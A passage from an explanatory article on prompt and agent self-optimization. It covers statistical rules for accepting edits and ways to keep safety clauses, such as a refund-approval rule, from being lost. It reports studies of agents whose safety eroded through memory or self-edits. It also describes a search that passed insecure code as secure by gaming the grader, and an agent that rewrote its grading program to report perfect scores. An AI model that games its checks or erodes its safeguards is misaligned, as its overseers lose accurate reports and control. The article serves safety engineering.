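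In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models solved the tasks, and a separate language model proposed one edit to their prompt per round. Each loop had 40 selection items, and a separate pool of 120 items served to audit the decisions. An accepted edit counted as false if accuracy on the audit pool did not rise. In the controlled setting, the starting prompt contained one harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real gain among otherwise noisy proposals:

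| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is within the noise of five runs, since the results of greedy acceptance varied by 30 points between runs. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations. However, an ordinary paired test on a fixed number of items made the same decisions, so these results show the value of testing but provide little evidence for betting scores in particular. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it was worth only 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18.

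In the other setting, no large gain was available and the agent sampled its answers, so its scores fluctuated from run to run. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were classed as false acceptances in the audit. Under this rule, the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one edit per run on average. Accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline under PACE and the other statistical rules.

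PACE's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately and assumes that the candidate was fixed before its evaluation. A run with 80 neutral candidates could therefore accept four of them on average without violating the guarantee. On the shop's 50 requests, the risk is much smaller, about 0.05% per neutral candidate, because it is rare to get eight discordant requests and even rarer to get eight straight wins. By the same calculation, PACE would have a 1.3% chance of accepting an edit that brings a 5-point improvement.

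### An error budget for the whole run

A guarantee for the whole run needs a rule for dividing the permitted error among tests whose number nobody knows in advance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the $k$-th test a level of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the budget for the run. These levels add up to at most $\delta$ however long the run lasts. With a budget of 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5% and the tenth 0.045%. On McNemar's test, the tenth candidate would need twelve wins without a loss. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar shrinking budget to agents that edit their own harness, and notes that the combined system has no safety proof when the agent writes the edits and each edit changes the conditions of later tests.

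Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared these rules over 30 rounds in six combinations of model and task. They also tested their own rule, TRUST, which controls a false discovery rate. Each round drew up to 40 items from a pool of 200, and 300 other items measured the true effects. The averages over the six combinations are:

| Rule | Final held-out gain | Accepted edits that brought no improvement |
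|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 46% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 3% |
| Familywise budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Familywise budget, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% |

The Bernstein version never accepted an edit, and the Hoeffding version accepted three in all its runs. PACE ended above greedy acceptance in only two of the six combinations, and TRUST's lead of 1.2 points over greedy acceptance could be due to chance. The starting harness contained planted weaknesses, so larger gains were possible under all the rules than is usual with a working prompt.

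TRUST also counts an edit as an error only if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. Gao and colleagues chose this tolerance so that useful edits could pass on little data, and few useless ones passed in practice. But under this guarantee, deleting the refund clause would never count as an error if it left the score unchanged or lowered it by 9 points. Under the run-level budget of Wu and colleagues, an edit with no effect counts as an error.

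### Stricter rules over complete runs

A rule for accepting edits can make better individual decisions and still lead to a worse prompt. Hu and Tang tested this in a pre-registered study of three alternatives to greedy acceptance, including McNemar's test at the 5% level.

Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in half, picks the best candidate on one half, and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other. On the shop's requests, a neutral rewrite that scores best on the first 25 would still beat the incumbent on the second 25 about 37% of the time.

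The Bayes gate accepts a candidate if its expected true gain is positive, given its measured gain and what earlier runs showed about typical rewrites. If the candidates' errors are independent, this amounts to requiring a measured gain above

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a rewrite, $s$ the spread of the true effects and $e$ the noise in one measured gain. Suppose the shop's rewrites lower performance by 2 points on average, with a spread of 3 points and noise of 4.5. The threshold is then 4.5 points. With a spread of only 1 point it would be about 40, so the optimizer would practically never accept anything. If rewrites are neutral on average, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision.

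In an exploratory test, Hu and Tang first compared the rules one decision at a time, with new items drawn for each decision. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mainly because it accepted fewer edits, doing so in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Of the edits it accepted, 59% were harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance.

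This advantage did not carry over to full runs, where the loop reused its selection items for 20 rounds. The table gives the final held-out gain in points and the number of accepted edits over all 32 runs of each rule, first with 16 selection items and then with 64.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K | Edits accepted | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
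| Greedy | 13.7 / 18.5 | 14.0 / 19.8 | −0.6 / 0.0 | 1.5 / −1.1 | 69 / 111 | 19 / 34 |
| McNemar at 5% | 6.3 / 14.6 | 1.8 / 13.6 | 0.0 / −0.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 | 3 / 28 | 0 / 5 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 / 17.7 | 7.6 / 15.9 | −2.3 / −1.1 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 31 / 60 | 5 / 16 |
| Bayes gate | 12.4 / 20.2 | 11.5 / 15.8 | 0.5 / −1.7 | −4.3 / −1.9 | 50 / 82 | 15 / 25 |

With 16 items, McNemar's test accepted almost no edits, so it avoided every harmful one but gave up 7 and 12 points on TREC. On average, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it (p = 0.19). With 64 items, McNemar's test did better than greedy acceptance on GSM8K, but that comparison was not among the study's planned hypotheses.

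PACE was not part of the pre-registered runs. In the one-decision test with 16 items, it rarely accepted an edit, because eight straight wins are rare among 16 items. A related betting rule accepted no edits in exploratory runs with 16 items. On TREC with 64 items, that rule accepted three edits over three runs of the 1.5B model and gained 16.0 points, close to the 17.8 gained by greedy acceptance. One large early improvement can account for most of a run's gain, so a strict rule loses little if it accepts that edit.

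Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report the opposite result for SkillOpt. Their rule combines a McNemar-type test with an extra penalty for every item that the old skill solved and the new one fails. It produced a higher final score than SkillOpt's own greedy rule in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, by 8.7 points on average. The penalty alone gained 6.2 points, so most of the benefit came from weighting these new failures more heavily. Wang and colleagues give no error bars or repeated runs, and they tuned the rule's settings on held-out data, but 20 results in the same direction are hard to attribute to luck alone. SkillOpt's small edits to a long skill document may also suit such a rule better than the full rewrites of short instructions that Hu and Tang tested.

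### An incumbent that is already hard to beat

Hu and Tang propose that lock-in explains their result: when items are reused, later candidates must beat a current prompt whose score was inflated by luck. Greedy acceptance then works like a stricter rule, and adding a threshold mostly blocks worthwhile edits.

The barrier can be high. By the late rounds with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by about two items, so a new rewrite that is just as good but not as lucky starts about two items behind.

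Measurements from runs that scored every candidate on held-out items are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection items fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a positive held-out effect fell less, from 50% to 16%, so the loop seems to have rejected many real improvements. But most of those late improvements were below 1.8 points, which is within the measurement error. The share of clearly better candidates fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent.

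Lock-in may also explain why the damage reported in *PACE* did not replicate. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but only a negligible one in the pre-registered study. They scored each prompt once per item and stored the result, so an incumbent kept any lucky score and was harder to replace. The PACE agents sampled their answers, and greedy acceptance made as many as 21 changes in a run with 40 items. If every prompt had kept its first score, 21 strict improvements would have raised that score by more than 50 points, but the setting offered no large gain. The loop therefore probably rescored the incumbent in each round. A lucky score would then be replaced before the next comparison, so it would not stop the next lucky candidate from being accepted.

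If this reading is right, a stricter rule for accepting edits matters most when the optimizer draws new items or rescores the current prompt each round, as So and colleagues did in their experiments with deleted safeguards.

### What stricter rules would do for a safety clause

None of the comparisons above tracked safety clauses, so the expected benefit for safety text is an inference from the arithmetic of these tests. On 50 new requests, a neutral deletion of the refund clause passes McNemar's test 1.2% of the time. After five attempts, each on new requests, the chance of losing the clause would be 6%, compared with 93% under greedy acceptance. After 20 attempts, it would be 22% under McNemar's test and about 1% under PACE.

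The closest experimental evidence is a simulation by Wu and colleagues that involved no prompts. Over 40 rounds, 30% of the proposed changes had no effect, and the rest helped or did harm. When each candidate was tested separately at the 5% level, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs accepted at least one useless or harmful change. When a single error budget covered the whole run, 0.15% to 0.20% did. Nearly all of the reduction came from accepting fewer changes with no effect, the category that neutral deletions would fall into.

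The budget lost more useful changes when the available gains were smaller. When large gains were available, it reduced the number of useful changes per run only from 5.4 to 5.0. When the best gains were smaller, the number fell from 1.3 to 0.3. These tests also used far more data than a small team has. The smaller gains correspond to a 1-point improvement in the shop, tested on up to about 5,000 requests.

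How much improvement a developer gives up by using a strict rule therefore depends on the starting prompt. Using McNemar's test meant giving up a lot of improvement on TREC because the loop began with a single sentence that almost any rewrite improved. When Hu and Tang started from an already optimized instruction and used 16 items, greedy acceptance produced no real improvement, so a rule that rejected every edit would have lost almost nothing. The shoe shop is in this position. With 256 items, greedy acceptance found real gains of a few points, and a strict rule could have missed some of them.

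A strict rule protects whatever the current prompt contains. If the refund clause is already missing, a rewrite that restores it also has a 1.2% chance of passing, so the developer should check the prompt before switching rules. A strict rule also offers little protection if the rewrite that drops the clause makes a large real improvement elsewhere, or if the clause itself lowers the score substantially. The only edit PACE accepted in its controlled runs removed an instruction that hurt the score, and it would likewise remove a safety clause that lowered the score substantially.

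## Making safety part of the selection

Better statistics only improve the estimate of the task score. Suppose the shop's developer knew exactly how many requests the assistant resolves: 70% with the refund clause and 72% without it. On 10,000 requests a month, deleting the clause would resolve 200 more. If 500 of the 10,000 concern refunds, and the assistant then pays out on one in ten without approval, the shop also makes 50 unapproved refunds. If the score counts those refunds as resolved requests, they make up a quarter of the gain. Whether deleting the clause is a good trade depends on what an unapproved refund costs, which the score doesn't measure.

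The developer therefore has to measure the behaviour the clause restricts, or protect the clause in a way that doesn't depend on the task score.

### Safe behaviour lost under task-only adaptation

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they adapted to ordinary tasks. Three of the results are:

| Agent | What the adaptation changed | Measure | Before | After |
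|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent, which operates a computer | The model's weights | Unsafe completions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| SE-Agent, which repairs software | Its memory, by adding text | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| A coding workflow built by AFlow | The sequence of model calls | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SEAgent and SE-Agent both became less safe although no safety clause was deleted. SEAgent trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks and afterwards carried out harmful instructions that it used to refuse. SE-Agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of software repairs, and reading them made it refuse less often. When the researchers told it to treat these strategies only as references, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%.

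AFlow is the closest of the three to a prompt optimizer because it searches for the workflow with the best score on harmless programming problems. The workflow it selected made three attempts at each problem and combined them in a final step. That step was biased toward detailed solutions, so for harmful requests it tended to pick the most complete malicious program.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, a case close to the shoe shop's. The agent's behaviour on ten test queries was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Here, too, the change came from text added to its memory.

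In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents became less safe in high-risk situations after storing experience from harmless tasks alone. Harmless experience can have this effect because it consists of examples of acting rather than refusing. Adding experience of refusals reduced the decline but made the agents refuse too much.

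The evidence on skills is harder to interpret because half of the 18 learning tasks in each sequence in *Practice Makes Unsafe* were malicious. Across 21 combinations of agent and learning method, performance on harmless tasks rose in 15, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. All 21 wrote unsafe procedures into their skills, so the problem was again added text.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to the loss of a clause. A personal assistant could edit its own instruction files, memory procedures or skills after everyday tasks. The researchers looked for four harms, including guardrail erosion, a weakening of the authorization or confirmation that the agent requires before it acts. In all comparisons but one, self-editing agents completed more tasks than identical agents that couldn't edit themselves, but every comparison also contained safety failures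 that the researchers traced to the edits. Some edits did harm by adding text. In the paper's main example, the assistant writes a rule that helps with one task but later leads it to disclose access information to someone who doesn't need it.

Das and colleagues searched for these failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary agent would become unsafe. They kept safety tests that the non-editing agent had passed, then reworded them up to five times to find versions that only the self-editing agent failed. Choosing tests that one agent has passed also makes that agent look safer than it is, which is another form of the winner's curse.

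Small safety tests can produce a ranking from noise. Imran Ahamed (2026), in *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, measured how well agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, before and after optimization with DSPy. Each cell of the benchmark had five user tasks. In the first run, BootstrapFewShot, which adds worked examples to a prompt, ranked above MIPROv2 and GEPA. Ahamed then ran two more random seeds and added a correction to the post. Over all three seeds, BootstrapFewShot scored lowest on the harder attack, resisting 60% of attempts compared with 73% for each of the other two. That difference is only two attempts out of 15, too small to make the new ranking more reliable than the first.

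All three optimizers scored below the unoptimized agent's 80%, but this difference is also within the noise. The unoptimized agent completed none of its tasks, so it may have resisted attacks mainly by doing very little. The benchmark did not test whether the optimizers deleted safety clauses.

### Locking the clause

The simplest protection is to prevent the optimizer from editing the clause. The shop stores the refund sentence separately, lets the optimizer rewrite the rest of the prompt, and joins the two before every run, including the scored ones. This needs no safety tests, and the sentence stays in the prompt even if a version without it would have scored higher by luck.

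*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this approach for prompts that a model rewrites in full. The optimizer combines and alters the best prompts of each generation, with business rules as fixed constraints. Before picking the next parents, the system either discards any prompt that breaks a rule or sets its fitness to zero. A prompt that omits a rule therefore can't pass the omission on to later prompts, however well it did on the task.

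The published results measure performance, not how well the filter catches violations. On 30 routing questions, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, which is two more correct answers. In a two-week live test, the complete system raised the share of questions that users resolved without human help by 9 percentage points.

A filter also throws away any good edits in the prompts it rejects. At the rate So and colleagues found for full rewrites, a filter that relies on a judge model would discard about one in six of them, probably some by mistake. Requiring the exact original sentence avoids the judge's mistakes but rejects harmless rewordings. Locking also preserves bad clauses, so a person has to change any rule that is outdated or really lowers performance.

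The main weakness of a lock is that it preserves a clause's wording but not the model's behaviour. The optimizer could leave the refund clause untouched and still add "Settle complaints about refunds on the spot". In So and colleagues' GEPA runs, the credential rules survived word for word, but a rewritten template still led a weaker model to misuse another user's login. A lock on the prompt also wouldn't have prevented the losses through memory or training described above.

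For some actions, the developer can enforce the rule outside the prompt. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoSafeHarness* that a written policy only makes compliance more likely, because the model that interprets the policy also decides whether to follow it. Their system searches for a written policy together with a program that can block or rewrite a tool call. The shop could make its payment tool reject any refund that lacks a supervisor's approval code. If the optimizer then deleted the clause, the tool would still block unapproved refunds, although the assistant might promise one to a customer.

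Strict enforcement can prevent legitimate tasks from being completed. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and field, a fixed defence called Progent cut the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 14.7%, but it also cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks from 83.1% to 56.4%. EvoSafeHarness fitted a harness to each combination, which required a separate search for each one. On held-out tasks, these harnesses had an attack success rate of 12.6% and a completion rate of 79.8%.

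### Rejecting edits that reduce safety

A developer can also test each prompt edit before accepting it. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes one component at a time, usually the safety prompt or a skill, and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It keeps the edit only if the average reward rises by a set margin without a decline in safety, performance on harmless tasks or quality of execution. The overall rate of successful attacks on one benchmark fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, but SafeEvolve also retrains the model, so this result doesn't show how much the acceptance rule contributes.

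This rule requires safety tests for every candidate, and with few tests it often rejects safe edits and accepts unsafe ones. Suppose the shop has 50 safety tests and two prompts get different results on 10% of them. By the same calculation as for task scores, the optimizer rejects an equally safe edit 41% of the time because its safety score appears to fall. It accepts an edit that raises the violation rate by 2 points 41% of the time, and one that raises it by 5 points 18% of the time. SafeEvolve compares prompts on internal tasks, so an optimizer that reuses the same tasks also gives unsafe edits repeated chances to look safe.

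*Practice Makes Unsafe* proposes checks at two points. When an agent writes a skill, one model marks unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them. When skills are retrieved for a later task, the system favours those with a good record and retires those that have led to harm. In new sessions of harmless tasks, these checks reduced the harm rate from 21.3% (16 of 75 tasks) to 4.0% (3 of 75), but the agent also completed fewer tasks. A variant that first tries each repair on harmless tasks cut the harm rate by 16 percentage points and kept the completion rate within 1.3 points of the rate without a safeguard.

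This safeguard suits agents that pick up bad instructions. It would not restore the shop's refund clause, because the repair step can't add text.

### Safety as a threshold or a second score

Another design looks for the prompt with the best task score among those that meet a safety threshold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, write this as

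$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \mu_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_2(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the prompt's true task performance, $\mu_2$ its true safety and $\tau$ the threshold. Their algorithm works in rounds. It tests the remaining prompts on some items, puts those that appear to meet the threshold first, and orders them by task score. The others follow in order of their safety score. The algorithm then drops the lower part of the list and spends the next round's budget on the rest.

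Li and colleagues mention safety as an example of a constraint, but their experiments are on summarization. The algorithm achieved more than 80% of the best permitted prompt's utility on one dataset and more than 90% on the other, compared with 20% to 50% for simpler methods.

The optimizer has only an estimate of each prompt's safety. In the paper's error bound, halving a prompt's distance from the safety threshold quadruples the evaluations needed to tell which side it is on, so a prompt just below the threshold is very hard to distinguish from one just above it. If less safe prompts also do better on the task, the apparently safe prompt with the highest task score may well be one that passed by luck. The method also assumes that at least one candidate is safe enough, and it returns a prompt even if none is.

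A weighted sum avoids the sharp cut-off. In *Survival of the Safest*, Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) alternate between edits that improve the task score and edits that improve security, then rank the prompts by a weighted sum of both. On a spelling task, one weighting produced a prompt with 71% accuracy and a security score of 0.44, and another produced one with 61% and 0.93. An intermediate prompt had 69% and 0.79. Developers can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up for security. However, the test had only 50 items, so the 10-point difference in accuracy is just five answers.

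The weights determine how large a task gain must be to offset a given loss in safety. With equal weights, a prompt that gains 4 points on the task and loses 3 on safety counts as an improvement. For the refund clause, the shop would have to decide how many resolved requests justify one unapproved refund, and a small error in that number could lead the optimizer to delete the clause.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, use a rule that makes such trades harder. They optimize coding agents for working code and for code that resists a known attack. For each objective $j$, let $z_j^*$ be the best score seen so far, $f_j(H)$ the score of harness $H$ and $\lambda_j$ a weight. The rule prefers the harness with the smallest value of

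$$\max_j \lambda_j\,\lvert z_j^* - f_j(H)\rvert,$$

which is its largest weighted shortfall. Suppose the best scores so far are 80% for function and 90% for security. One harness scores 80% and 74%, another 71% and 82%. A weighted sum with equal weights picks the first, by 77 to 76.5. The shortfall rule picks the second, whose largest shortfall is 9 points compared with 16. Harmony Harness runs several such comparisons with different weights and keeps a harness for each.

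Yu and colleagues compared ways of accepting a new harness on 30 tasks that involve repairing C and C++ code:

| Acceptance rule | Code works | Code is secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Function only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Largest shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

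The threshold rule left security almost unchanged, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the rule giving no credit for improvement above the threshold. But all these scores come from the tasks that guided the search, so they partly reflect luck in selection. In the last column, the weighted sum and the largest shortfall differ by two tasks.

The results on new tasks are more informative. Harmony Harness produced code that was both working and secure on 86.7% of new tasks with familiar kinds of bug, compared with 50.0% for the starting harness. With unfamiliar kinds, the figures were 66.7% and 36.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an older system that combines both objectives into one reward, gained 20 points of security on the search tasks but gained nothing on either group of new tasks. When another optimizer targeted function alone, security fell on three of four groups of new tasks across two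 benchmarks, but only by about one or two tasks per group.

Optimizing for safety alone rewards excessive refusal, because a harness that refuses every request withstands every attack. EvoSafeHarness therefore reports attack results and completed legitimate tasks separately. The shop also needs both kinds of test, because an assistant that refuses to discuss refunds would get a perfect score on safety tests alone.

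### The winner's curse in safety scores

Once safety results influence which prompt survives, they are subject to the same bias as task scores. Suppose a prompt violates the refund clause on 5% of the requests where it applies. It passes 50 independent tests without a violation with probability

$$0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\%.$$

If 20 such prompts have independent results, there is an 80% chance that at least one has a clean record. The optimizer would then report a violation rate of zero for a prompt that breaks the rule in 5% of such requests. Similar rewrites tend to fail the same tests, which lowers the chance of a clean record. If they all passed and failed together, the chance would be 7.7%.

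Even for a single prompt chosen in advance, zero violations in 50 tests is weak evidence of safety. The highest violation rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^{50} = 0.05$, which is 5.8%. For the cleanest of 20 prompts, a Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.0025, and the limit rises to 11.3%. To rule out a rate above 1% for one prompt at 95% confidence, the shop needs 299 tests without a violation.

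A filter with few tests lets most unsafe prompts through. Suppose four of 20 candidates never violate the safety clause and the other 16 violate it 5% of the time. Requiring a clean record on 50 tests admits the four safe prompts and an average of 1.2 unsafe ones. Requiring it on only ten tests admits an average of 9.6 unsafe ones. In both cases, every prompt that passes has a measured violation rate of zero, so the scores can't show which are safe.

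If a prompt is chosen only for its task score, its safety score doesn't have this bias, provided that luck on the task tests is unrelated to luck on the safety tests. The safety score is still noisy, but it is correct on average.

### Gaming and luck

A perfect safety score can also come from gaming, where a system satisfies a test without having the property the test should measure. In one variant of Harmony Harness, the model that proposed edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search kept every new harness whose share of working code did not fall. The search recorded all 30 solutions as working and withstanding the attack, but Yu and colleagues inspected the winning harness's output and found that the code was not secure.

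Luck alone is a poor explanation for that perfect score, though it could have helped a harness that was already good. A harness that still succeeded on 46.7% of tasks, like the starting one, would get all 30 right about once in eight billion attempts. One with a true success rate of 90% would do so 4% of the time, and among 20 independent harnesses that good, at least one would do so 58% of the time.

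Testing on new items removes the effect of luck in selection and exposes solutions fitted to particular tasks. Some versions from the Darwin Gödel Machine assumed that every bug was of a type common in the search set, which helps explain why their security gains disappeared elsewhere. But if a harness exploits a flaw in the grader, the exploit can also work on new items. Detecting it requires a different grader or a person who reads the output.

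The developer also has to prevent the optimizer from changing the grader. When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the protections around the scoring files, the agent edited the grading program, and every reported score was 100%. The perfect score described above occurred with the protections in place.

### A non-inferiority test

An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for approving a prompt's safety because it assumes the new prompt is as safe as the old one, so weak data favour approval. If the new prompt violates the refund clause three times in 50 tests and the old one never does, the one-sided p-value is 12.5%. The increase isn't statistically significant, yet the data are compatible with a true increase of more than 10 percentage points.

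EvoSafeHarness has an early check that also favours letting candidates through. It stops a candidate only when there is strong statistical evidence that the candidate is worse than no defence by more than a set margin. This is a reasonable way to save computing time because a full evaluation follows, but it would be a poor final check.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new prompt is unacceptably worse, and the developer approves the prompt only if the data rule that out. For the refund clause, the procedure is:

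1. Before the optimizer runs, the developer sets a margin $M$, the largest acceptable increase in the violation rate.
2. The developer collects new requests on which an assistant could violate the clause, and keeps them away from the optimizer.
3. Once the optimizer has finished, the developer runs the original prompt and the single chosen prompt on every request.
4. Let $d$ be the new prompt's violation rate minus the original's, and $q$ the share of requests on which only one of the two violates the clause. The upper confidence limit is approximately

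$$d + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q - d^2}{n}}.$$

5. The developer approves the new prompt only if this limit is below $M$.

Suppose the margin is 2 points and there are 400 requests. On five of them, only the new prompt violates the clause, and on three, only the original does. The measured increase is 0.5 points and the upper limit is 1.7, so the new prompt passes. If the five were eight instead, the increase would be 1.25 points and the upper limit 2.6, so the new prompt would fail, although the original might be no safer.

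If neither prompt violates the clause, the formula gives a limit of zero, which is too low. The exact calculation for clean records applies instead. With that calculation, 149 tests without a violation are enough to rule out a violation rate above 2%.

The next table shows roughly how many requests give an equally safe prompt an 80% chance of passing, from $n \approx 6.18\,q/M^2$.

| Discordant requests | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
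|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 | 770 | 120 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 1,550 | 250 |

Collecting these requests takes the most work, because each one has to involve a situation where the clause matters. The shop can write test requests itself or have a model generate them, but the rate for real customers may then differ from the estimate. The test also counts large and small violations equally, so the shop may want a separate limit on the amount refunded. A locked clause needs the test too, because edits elsewhere in the prompt can change how the assistant follows it.

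The margin limits the loss in each comparison, but losses can add up over the many comparisons an optimizer makes. If the developer compares each week's prompt with the previous week's, a 2-point margin allows a loss of up to 20 points over ten approved changes. The developer should therefore compare every new prompt with the original, which includes the refund clause, using a new set of requests each time.
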